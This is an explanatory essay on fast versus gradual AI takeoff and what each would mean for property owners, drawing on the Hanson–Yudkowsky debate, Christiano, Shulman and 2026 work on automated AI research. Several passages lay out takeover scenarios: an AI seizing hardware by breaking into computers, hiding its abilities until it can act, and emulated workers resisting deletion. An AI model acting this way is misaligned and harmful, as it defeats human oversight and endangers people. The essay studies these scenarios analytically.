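# One sudden AI takeoff or a shared economic transition, and what each would mean for existing owners

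## The two scenarios and the questions that separate them

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which AI makes the world economy grow much faster. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how it will happen. Some think a single AI will improve itself in a short burst and become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Others expect something like a faster Industrial Revolution, with many firms, countries and AIs taking part and trading with one another throughout. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008, and later writers have kept much of their vocabulary.

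Yudkowsky's scenario is called "foom". A research team has a program that does AI research badly. The program rewrites part of its own code, does the research slightly better, and rewrites itself again. Outsiders notice little at this stage because the program is still weak. Then the improvements begin to compound. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the blog posts, Hanson paraphrases the claim as a jump from much stupider than humans to much smarter in under a week. Yudkowsky himself writes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and adds that the AI could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades. His example is molecular manufacturing, which the AI might reach by ordering custom proteins over the internet from suppliers with a seventy-two-hour turnaround. If nobody can overrule the AI after that, it is a singleton, meaning a single decision-making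 power at the top of the world.

Hanson based his reply on the kind of AI he understood best, emulations, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. Once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, he expects dozens of groups to try. In his scenario, most fail within a decade, but one succeeds, with its nearest rival probably no more than about a year behind. Some project starts selling emulations when they cost less than the workers they replace, then spends months or years winning over regulators and customers. Fast emulations work on better chips and cheaper emulations, and the whole economy speeds up. Nobody comes to rule the world, though the leading firm's shareholders become extremely rich and the leading country might dominate as much as Britain once did.

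The difference matters a good deal to anyone who owns something. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, starts from the observation that roughly 60% of the economy goes to people as wages and most of the rest goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. The wage share has held up surprisingly well through two centuries of automation, though economists argue over whether it has slipped in recent decades. It will not hold up if AIs come to do nearly all work more cheaply than people can. A household would then live on what it owns or on what relatives, charities or the state give it. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, expected emulations to push wages below what a human needs to survive, in which case someone who lost a shareholding could not make up for it by going back to work.

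Yudkowsky described the contrast this way: "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." A worried person can buy shares in the firms that build the machines if the transition is slow, but it is unclear whether those shares would ever pay out in a sudden one. He had already said he would distrust a company with world-conquering plans if it talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who believed in such plans would not behave that way.

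### From Good's paragraph to the arguments of 2026

The idea predates the blog. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in his essay *The coming technological singularity*, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. In the passage, Good covers the feedback loop and the worry about control, but not how long the explosion would take or how many people would own a share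 in it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated both questions in a series of posts in November and December 2008, and again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts as a book, with a transcript of the live debate and Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paper.

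Some of the two men's predictions have since come true or failed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their forecasts, credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI to arrive before emulations. It credits Hanson with expecting AI designs to converge, so that improvements would pass easily from one project to another, and with recognizing how much computing power would matter. It concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall. That seems fair on the listed items, but they are side predictions, and nobody has yet seen a takeoff of either kind.

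Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, moved the argument away from brain emulation. He contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy, and thought the second more likely. He called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, as Scott Alexander (2022) notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year and doubling in one takes 100%, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He held this view tentatively and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He and Yudkowsky tried without success to settle their differences on a chat server in September 2021, in an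 exchange recorded in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*.

The question returned in 2026 and drew in far more people, because AI systems had begun to do a real part of the work of building AI. On September 28 the research organisation GovAI released *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. In one of their scenarios, a year's advances take only weeks, according to Olson (2026) in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Olson also reports that, according to the paper, shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs could each prevent an explosion.

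The day before, Naam (2026) had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no such explosion was imminent. By November the dispute had become a regular topic. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) included the question of whether recursive self-improvement, meaning AI doing the research that produces better AI, would arrive in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 and defended that date against readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Smith (2026) summarised both camps in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* and doubted that they were arguing about the right thing.

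Most of that autumn's argument was about whether AI research can speed itself up. The question of what happens to property afterwards had come up in February, when the podcast AXRP devoted an episode, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), to the proposal that AIs should own things, so that they come to depend on the same legal system that protects human owners.

### Four questions that people run together

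"Fast or slow takeoff" sounds like one question. It contains at least four, and a person can answer them in almost any combination.

One question is how fast AI ability rises, where ability means what systems can do in the laboratory, whether or not anyone outside has access to them.

One question is how fast the economy changes, which can differ greatly from how fast AI ability grows. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky seriously thought AI could end the world before ordinary buyers could get self-driving cars. Regulators can delay a car for years, but they have no such control over a program that runs without their approval. A capable AI might also hide its ability until it was ready to act. In either case, the growth figures would look ordinary until very late. Christiano's test uses world output, so it measures the economy directly and AI ability only indirectly.

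How many powers end up on top? Speed matters here mainly in comparison with the lead, which is how far ahead in time the most advanced project is of the next. Suppose the lead is one year. If the climb from human level to far beyond it takes a week, the leader finishes 51 weeks before its rival starts. If the climb takes ten years, the rival is climbing too for the last nine, close enough to copy, compete and object. Hanson said his main difficulty with foom was that its timescale was so much shorter than the leads and reaction times of ordinary teams. Yudkowsky thought Hanson differed from most critics in objecting more to "local" than to "fast", and wrote that a foom lasting two years would support his own argument equally well. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult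 but hardly unheard of. The GovAI paper also warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones.

One question is whether the dominant powers would respect property, which their number does not settle. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky objected when Hanson seemed to equate dominance with hostility. He said a mind stronger than every other could still leave people alone if it had been built to want that. Shulman argued that property could be insecure even with many powers, because emulations would spread across borders without a universal system of property law and many states would find war profitable. He said people who could no longer earn would have the most to lose.

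| Case | Rise in AI ability | Change in the economy | Powers on top | Human property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom by an AI with goals its makers did not intend | Days or weeks | Little until the end | One | Ignored |
| Foom by an AI that protects owners | Days or weeks | Sudden, afterwards | One | Respected |
| Fast but shared: several laboratories surge close together | Months | A few years | Several | Respected |
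| Hanson's emulation economy | Years | Years | Many | Mostly respected |
| Slow, but ending in one ruler | Decades | Decades | One | Depends on the ruler |
| Shulman's scramble among states | Months or years | Years | Many | Seized |

Gradual growth gets the least attention of these routes to a single ruler, or singleton, and it needs no breakthrough. A firm or country that starts with 1% of world output and grows at 30% a year, while everyone else grows at 10%, will produce half of the total in under 28 years. States could also create a singleton by treaty.

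The rows are all possible, but not necessarily equally likely. A very fast takeoff makes a single winner easier to imagine, and a long transition gives courts and legislatures time to adapt. But those are empirical claims about leads, copying and institutions, and each needs its own evidence. Even strong evidence that AI progress will be explosive would not, by itself, show who will own the results.

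### What counts as keeping an investment

A property right is a claim, recognised by others and enforced by some authority, to use a thing, take the income from it, sell it and exclude other people from it. People in stable countries can easily forget the enforcement. A share in a company is an entry in a register, and it has value only while courts, police and the company's managers honour that entry.

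Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment, and either an AI or a human government could do it. Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood emulations would let a private firm release them without nationalising it first. If the government paid the firm's investors nothing, they would lose their whole stake even though no AI had rebelled. The main reason to expect restraint, given in Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, is that anyone who makes expropriation normal has to fear being next. It is hard to know whether that fear would still protect owners who have become weak and economically useless.

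Dilution is harder to notice, because an owner's share of total wealth falls only when others' wealth grows faster, without anyone taking anything. When a start-up issues new shares in a funding round, for example, the founders' existing shares become a smaller fraction of the company. The same can happen to a whole class of people if the new wealth goes to AIs, or to whoever owned the right companies at the start.

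"I will keep my investments" can mean that the owner keeps the legal title, the purchasing power or the share of total wealth. Suppose someone holds $1 million in a world whose wealth comes to $500 trillion. Over ten years total wealth grows a hundredfold, this person's holdings grow tenfold, and ordinary prices stay the same. The owner still has legal title and can buy ten times as much food, medicine and machinery, but their share of world wealth has fallen by nine-tenths, from one part in 500 million to one part in 5 billion. Purchasing power also depends on what the owner wants to buy. If the price of seaside land rises in step with total wealth, the owner can afford only a tenth as much of it as before.

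An owner can also keep some of the three while losing others. A tax that takes every dividend and gain leaves the owner with a title that has lost nearly all its value. An owner whose factory the government buys at full market price loses the title but stays as rich as before. Someone who only wants to live comfortably may care only about purchasing power over ordinary goods. Share matters more to anyone who hopes to outbid others for scarce land or energy, or to keep a say in how companies and countries are run.

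In the 2008 exchange, Hanson argued that self-interest would discourage the rich and powerful from capricious destruction, as it always had. If he is right, self-interest protects owners' titles to their property, but their share of total wealth could still shrink. Shulman warned that even a well-meaning government could leave humans with too little to live on if it divided wealth equally among all minds and emulations vastly outnumbered people.

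## The case for a sudden takeoff by a single AI

If Yudkowsky is right, an owner's title, purchasing power and share of wealth will all depend on the goals built into one machine. He reached this view through a theory about where good designs come from, which he sketched in June 2008 and expanded that autumn in the posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

If you rearranged a car's atoms at random, the result would almost certainly not be a working vehicle, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements can carry anyone anywhere. The car's designers found one of them. Yudkowsky calls any process that can do this an optimisation process, and he takes a mind's power to be its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. A mind invents by searching among possible designs and plans by searching among possible futures. Natural selection is also an optimisation process,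 even though no one directs it, because it produces organisms that are improbably good at reproducing.

### An improver that stays the same

Yudkowsky then distinguishes the thing being improved from the process that improves it. A cat is very complicated, but the process that produced it is fairly simple. Genes mutate and recombine, and animals with more useful genes leave more offspring. Over billions of years this process produced better and better animals, but those animals almost never changed the process. Sexual reproduction was a rare exception, because it let selection try new combinations of genes.

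He sees the same pattern in human science. Each discovery makes others easier, so progress has accelerated for thousands of years, but the brains making the discoveries have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Writing and the experimental method help people think, though he considers their effect on the brain shallow. Whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs from evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it.

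An AI that understood its own code would remove that fixed layer. If its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can apply the answer to its own code and start the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compares this to a bondholder who stops spending the interest and uses it to buy more bonds.

He does not think every program that works on itself will take off. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and a faster compiler finds proportionally more savings in the same time. The second pass brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including its rules for writing rules. It became champion at a war game without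 having played a human, and then it stopped finding improvements.

His example of the opposite case is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.9994 others to split, the reaction dies away. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to either stall or improve explosively. For it to improve steadily at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, which he thinks is very unlikely. A stalled AI might suddenly start improving again. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors, with fifty years of planned improvements ahead of it. It breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gains thousands of times as much hardware. He thinks the largest jump would come when the AI could do AI theory as well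 as its makers.

Much of his evidence that returns do not shrink too quickly comes from comparing humans with other apes. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution produced that difference in a few million years, without anything like a thousandfold increase in selection pressure. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show that evolution had not hit diminishing returns. That seems right, because this is a single case, and how hard it was for evolution to build a better brain may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a mind to improve itself.

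### Whether history tests the theory

Hanson also objected that the theory was new and untested, while he relied on ideas about innovation that many researchers had studied for decades. He then tried to test the theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, the largest accelerations should coincide with them. As he read the theory, natural selection and human culture should have produced the biggest jumps, followed by cells and sex in biology and by writing and science among humans.

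The historical record did not fit Yudkowsky's theory well. Hanson took five dramatic events from the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two were the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, and both belonged to the lesser group. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each seemed to raise growth rates by a similar factor, although the theory implied that the first increase should be far larger than the others. Hanson also doubted that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help much with crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

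Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was drawing the wrong graph. Population and output, he said, are distant effects of better design and can even fall as designs improve. A new kind of wolf might burn 10% more energy a day and hunt 20% better. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves will replace the old ones, and the total number of wolves will fall even though evolution has produced a better hunter. Yudkowsky wanted to plot design effort against the quality of the resulting designs, with no time axis.

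Hanson said that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky replied that he was predicting only that the curves would miss the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff, which required much less of his theory than predicting a date or a doubling time. He added that historical data usually fit more than one explanation. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, might depend on the passage of time, on rising investment, or on the efforts of researchers whose brains stay the same. If it depends on the researchers, chips should improve faster once the chips are doing the research. The data up to 2008 could not distinguish between these explanations, because all chip research had been done by people thinking at ordinary human speed.

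This defends the theory against Hanson's test, but if output growth is too remote to count against the theory, it can't be evidence for the theory either. Nobody has a unit for the quality of designs, so the only support left is the proposed mechanism. The mechanism gives a good reason to think old trends could break, but much less reason to think they will break within a week.

Years later, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blog post by a supporter of Yudkowsky's view, pointed out that people would predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York by working out what the explosion does, not from the length of past economic transitions. Hanson replied in the comments that the post offered no other basis for estimating rates. The bomb is a good example of when to ignore a trend, but physicists can calculate the effects of a blast, and nobody can yet calculate the effects of a program that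 rewrites itself.

### Why the gains would stay in one place

Even an explosive improvement might spread to everyone. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding within a few years. Yudkowsky explained that if a group creates 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. To outpace the rest of the world, a project has to bring most of the work it depends on in-house.

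AI could do the engineers' thinking itself. Yudkowsky expected this work to produce insights, meaning pieces of knowledge that make a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He also expected these insights to be hard to pass from one AI to another. Two AIs that look at the same apple may store what they learn in incompatible forms, and an improvement to one program's code may be useless in another's. Hanson asked why discoveries would not spread among AIs as they do among people. So far, events have favored Hanson's view, because AI designs have converged.

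Advanced manufacturing would also put the supply chain under the AI owner's control. Yudkowsky had in mind molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Such a factory could make its own solar cells, computers and more factories, so its owner would not need a chip supplier or a power company. He thought that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because it could not have built the chip factories needed to make such computers, but that a molecular factory with a library of designs might have been enough.

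Yudkowsky accepted that nanotechnology alone could arrive gradually. Machines might make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, with rival countries close behind and nuclear weapons still deterring an attack. The race becomes unstable when the researchers are also software. In one example, a team gets working emulations a day before anyone else and runs them at ten thousand times human speed. In an hour they do about a year of work, which they use to reach a hundred thousand times human speed. In the next hour they do over ten years of work and reach a million times human speed. At that speed, they can do about 2,500 years of research in the remaining 22 hours of their lead. Yudkowsky did not expect events to go this way, but used the example to show that a lead of only a day might allow far more research than its length suggests.

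Hanson thought futurists habitually overrate self-sufficiency. Small isolated groups do become more capable, he wrote, but groups that trade remain far ahead of them. When Yudkowsky suggested that a few mail-order proteins might be enough to start a takeover, Hanson remarked on how much a week-old AI that had made no other visible mark on the world would have to know to turn those proteins into an industry stronger than everyone else's combined. Fast thinking would help, but some of the knowledge would presumably have to come from experiments, which don't run a million times faster just because the AI thinks a million times faster.

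Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs shared their improvements with one another, people could not install them. In an economy of AIs that upgrade one another, he wrote, humans are "like a country that no one can invest in". Humans could therefore be left behind even if Hanson is right about trade among AIs.

### Shulman's loyal copies

Carl Shulman described how a single project could come to rule by copying emulated experts, without molecular factories or a program that rewrites itself. He started from Hanson's own scenario, in which a project can run an emulation for less than a worker's wage. The project can train one emulated engineer and copy it as many times as its hardware allows. If a government gives it a large part of the country's server farms, it can have millions of expert copies work on making emulations cheaper, and each saving lets the same machines run more copies. Hanson objected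 that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that only this project could turn its money into expert researchers at such a low price.

The copies could also be unusually united. People in governments and armies want different things, which limits what their leaders can do. A state that scanned only committed nationalists or ideologues could build a workforce from their copies and have them monitor one another. Shulman thought a state with a lead in emulations could use such a workforce to disarm the world's dictatorships. Hanson doubted that copies would stay loyal to each other, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He expected profit-seeking projects to scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power.

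Shulman then gave the example of Google servers that house millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. A new programming language makes her skills obsolete, copies of Bob do the work more cheaply, and the Alices face deletion because they cannot pay their rent. If they resist, the servers' owners face a huge number of fast, capable minds with nothing to lose, and will probably be expropriated. If the Alices don't resist, somebody has found a way to make millions of minds accept their own deaths, and could use the same control to take over the world.

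Hanson thought gentler methods would be enough. Lenders could put tracking devices in rented hardware, replace obsolete workers gradually, or promise them retirement in a cheap, slow simulation. He thought this carried no more danger of dictatorship than repossessing cars. There is probably some middle ground between rebellion and total obedience, but losing hardware is much more serious for an emulation than losing a car is for a driver, because the emulation stops existing unless someone pays for its retirement.

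### A lead large enough to rule

In all these stories, the winner has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to secure control of the world. A project with this advantage might decline to rule, or hand the advantage to an international body. If it uses the advantage to take control, it becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton.

Yudkowsky thought that whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest would depend on how smoothly the technology advanced. If progress is smooth enough, no project pulls ahead, even if they all keep their discoveries secret. If progress is somewhat steeper, a leader can pull ahead by compounding its gains, but only if it doesn't trade its discoveries. If progress comes in sudden jumps, one more discovery can give a project the option of taking over, even if all the projects had shared their earlier work.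 He put nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third. Hanson worried that talk of winner-take-all races would help cause them, because people who expect such a race prepare for one. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen, but only in the second case.

In 2008 he also wrote down some outcomes that would embarrass him. In one, an AI that could not usefully modify itself would still improve fairly smoothly to average human ability because its programmers kept improving it. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. In another, which he thought should not happen at all, such an AI would continue past the smartest humans just as smoothly, with no explosion. Progress since then has looked a good deal like the first outcome. The debate in 2026 was roughly about whether the second would follow.

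In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff, focusing less on molecular factories than he had before and more on thresholds. Christiano argued that a slightly weaker AI would come before an extremely powerful one and would already have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky agreed that the weaker AI would come first but denied that it would have transformed the economy. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human brain's technology and nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. He accepted that gradient descent, the method used to train current AI systems, leads somewhat more towards broad, shallow abilities that improve smoothly. But he still expected someone to find a deeper kind of generality before the shallow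 kind had doubled the world economy. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes no claim about the speed of takeoff.

### What the winner's goals mean for owners

Yudkowsky told Christiano what he expected to happen to the economy: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If he is right, there would be no boom beforehand for investors to share in, and even a fund that held every company in the world would earn ordinary returns until everyone died.

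More people survive in Shulman's version, but creditors fare hardly any better. He imagined an emulation project borrowing secretly from a few billionaires to rent computers. It could offer extremely high interest, but if it succeeded, no court could make it pay, so the lenders would have to rely on its honour. Shareholders, landlords and holders of government bonds would be in the same position.

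Existing owners would keep their property if the winning AI's goals favoured it. An AI built to protect existing property rights could enforce them better than any court does today. One built only to care about people might keep everyone comfortable without preserving their shareholdings. Yudkowsky expected an AI whose goals were set carelessly or by accident to take everything, including the atoms in its owners' bodies, because he thought it would gain far more that way than by trading. Even so, he found a world without a single ruler abhorrent, because countless powerful minds would spend their resources on defence and nobody could stop the worst of them. Diversifying a portfolio would not protect against these outcomes, so on his view an owner would do better to influence who builds the first such AI and what goals they give it.

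## The case for a world-wide economic transition

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, but doubted that one machine would cause it alone. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he put the chance of a hand-coded AI going suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it at over 10%. Hanson started from how economies have grown, whereas Yudkowsky had reasoned from how a mind might improve itself. Hanson came to expect a change almost as dramatic but spread across the whole world.

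### Growth modes

A growth mode is a long era in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for such eras in two million years of world output. Because nobody measured output for most of that time, the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, since people who live near subsistence each produce roughly the same amount. Hanson updated De Long's figures with newer population estimates for the distant past, which gave him 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC.

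He then fitted three exponential curves, for foraging, farming and industry, and joined them with this formula:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. If a is 1, the two outputs add up. A much larger a makes the economy jump to whichever mode is bigger, and an a near 0 makes the change very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. That makes some sense, because farmers took land from foragers, while factories and farms helped each other.

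| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of the economy | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times | More than 9.2 |

The speed-up for foraging is measured against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. The three speed-ups are similar, so Hanson asked what another would do. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each speed-up gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new growth mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. The industrial era has already had more doublings than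 farming or foraging did, so by that count the next mode is overdue. If industry lasts sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the change comes around 2072.

Hanson gave a simpler version in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He started from a doubling time of about 15 years, expected growth to speed up 60 to 250 times, and concluded that the economy would soon be doubling every week to every month. But a speed-up of that size would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and today's doubling time of about 25 years to between five weeks and five months. He expected output to be doubling annually within three years of the first clear sign, and then perhaps to grow a millionfold in the next two. By 2023, in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he was writing of a transition lasting roughly a decade.

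The weeks-long doubling time depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fits the data nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for his preferred fit. Extrapolating from that sum gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. His preferred fit has also overestimated growth since then. When two modes are equally large, as they are in the fit for 2020, the formula averages their growth rates, which implies a doubling about every twelve and a half years. The world economy has been growing about half that fast. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

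There may not have been separate growth modes. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies levelled off. The historical data may be too poor to decide between these accounts. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built a statistical model of such data, said the data were so bad that fancy mathematics might be no better than verbal debate. But on Davidson's account, growth could also take off again if output could buy more workers, which would be possible with machines that do human work.

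Hanson thought that only a replacement for human labour could cause the next jump. Farming, energy and transport are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a large improvement in one of them changes the total very little. He thought the same of nanotechnology, which had a large role in Yudkowsky's account, because it would make only manufacturing capital cheaper, and that capital was less than a tenth of the American economy. Most income, by contrast, is paid as wages. Factories could make machine workers much faster than parents can raise children, and the machines would keep getting cheaper as computers did. A bigger market for computers would then fund more work on improving them.

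### The race to copy a brain

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post of 22 November 2008, Hanson described how this might happen with emulations. He argued that a long-shot attempt to copy a brain might be worth a trillion dollars to the world, but investors would keep only a small part of that benefit, and nobody able to direct a trillion dollars would believe the people asking for it. He therefore expected the race to start only once the cost had fallen below a billion dollars.

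The first working emulation is probably too expensive to sell, but news of it attracts enormous investment. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected that rivals could copy the successful method without starting over. He therefore thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead.

The leader then has to make its emulation cheaper. Its engineers try many shortcuts, checking after each one that the emulation is still sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily, mostly through many small improvements, before further savings became hard to find. The group that makes the first emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first seller may not be the first to make them very cheap, since that also takes good relations with suppliers and regulators. Selling emulations reveals information about how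 they work, but Hanson thought the revenue would be too tempting to give up. The whole economy speeds up once emulations are cheap.

Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding it well enough to make it smarter too. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed. That is a reasonable explanation of how early efficiency gains could come without such understanding, since leaving out useless detail is easier than redesigning a mind. It is less clear that later gains could come without it.

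Shulman objected that organisations often keep technical secrets for months or longer, and that the Manhattan Project kept its work from the Nazis, though not from the Soviet Union. Hanson said he had never claimed that secrets always leak, only that human projects leak far more to one another than humans did to chimpanzees. Projects could meet that very low standard and still keep a secret for a month, which may be enough if emulations can do years of research in that time.

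A week earlier, Hanson had included leaks in a longer list of factors that affect how much better the best product is than the second best. His example was several firms designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The gap grows if past winners find it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if the firms buy parts from each other, if they can see what their rivals are doing, and if they share standards that let them use what they see. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

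The two men therefore agreed fairly well about which factors would matter but disagreed about how AI would rate on those factors. Hanson divided an AI into its architecture, the few most important design features, and its content, the many small parts it accumulates. If content matters most and developers share it, the whole industry can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A project could pull ahead through insights into architecture, but it would need a great many. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power would make it about a million times more powerful, and Hanson guessed that taking over the world would require around sixty doublings. In his years as an AI researcher, he had mostly seen variations on a few recycled architectures.

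Robin Hanson gave more evidence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). The speed and efficiency of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every academic field the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, was a sudden jump, but he thought computer science had seen jumps of that size before. These comparisons are evidence against a sudden leap by one team, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that does the research itself, because people made all the earlier improvements.

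### Why first movers gained less each time

In June 2008, a few months before the debate, Hanson wrote two blog posts about "transition inequality", his term for how much people gained by being the first to adopt a new growth mode. He thought it had been shrinking. *History of Transition Inequality* began with the first multi-cellular organisms, probably a tiny lineage, which soon came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. At a few points in human prehistory, a few thousand people at most became the ancestors of everyone alive now, and later waves of migrants out of Africa seem to have almost completely replaced earlier ones. Farmers did not replace foragers so thoroughly. In Europe, Africa and Bali, the invading farmers accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the later population, and the earlier inhabitants accounted for the rest because they learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Western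 Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson estimated that starting the Industrial Revolution had increased Western Europeans' share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

*Outside View of Singularity*, published the next day, offered three possible explanations for the trend. First, people had become better at sharing information, so an insight could spread without its discoverers replacing everybody else. Second, economies had come to depend on one another over larger areas. Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained more on outsiders. Third, each doubling of the economy took fewer generations. If a generation is 25 years, a foraging economy needed about 9,000 generations to double and a farming economy about 36, while an industrial economy can double within one. A head start of a tenth of a doubling time would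 have given early foragers 900 generations to outbreed their neighbours, and early farmers fewer than four.

The point about generations could easily reverse with AI, because software can be copied in minutes. Hanson thought the trends in information and trade were more robust. A reader commented, though, that a rival can take a machine apart to see how it works but can't do this with code that stays on its owner's server.

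Descendants are also an odd measure of how property owners fared, since a family can have many descendants and still lose its land. Another reader thought that inequality of power was what mattered. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in output than in population. His figures do suggest that people who missed the start of a new era increasingly survived it, but they show little about what those people still owned.

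### Why newcomers would join existing law

A shared transition could still go badly for humans if the AIs cooperated and left people out. Yudkowsky thought AIs without built-in concern for people would find it trivially easy to remove "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" from their legal system. He also thought the human economy relies on evolved feelings such as honour, and that truly selfish people would have to spend vastly more on policing each other.

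Hanson replied in a post titled "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?" that economists' simplest models already assume agents who are selfish, live forever and make no mistakes, so to a first approximation the models apply equally to people and AIs. These agents cooperate well. They may need somewhat more policing than people do, but a global economy of them would survive. AIs might even find it easier than people to make credible promises, since they could show their intentions by revealing the inside of their minds. Hanson thought AIs would need courts and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and wouldn't endanger those institutions by attacking humans. He later developed this argument in "Prefer Law to Values".

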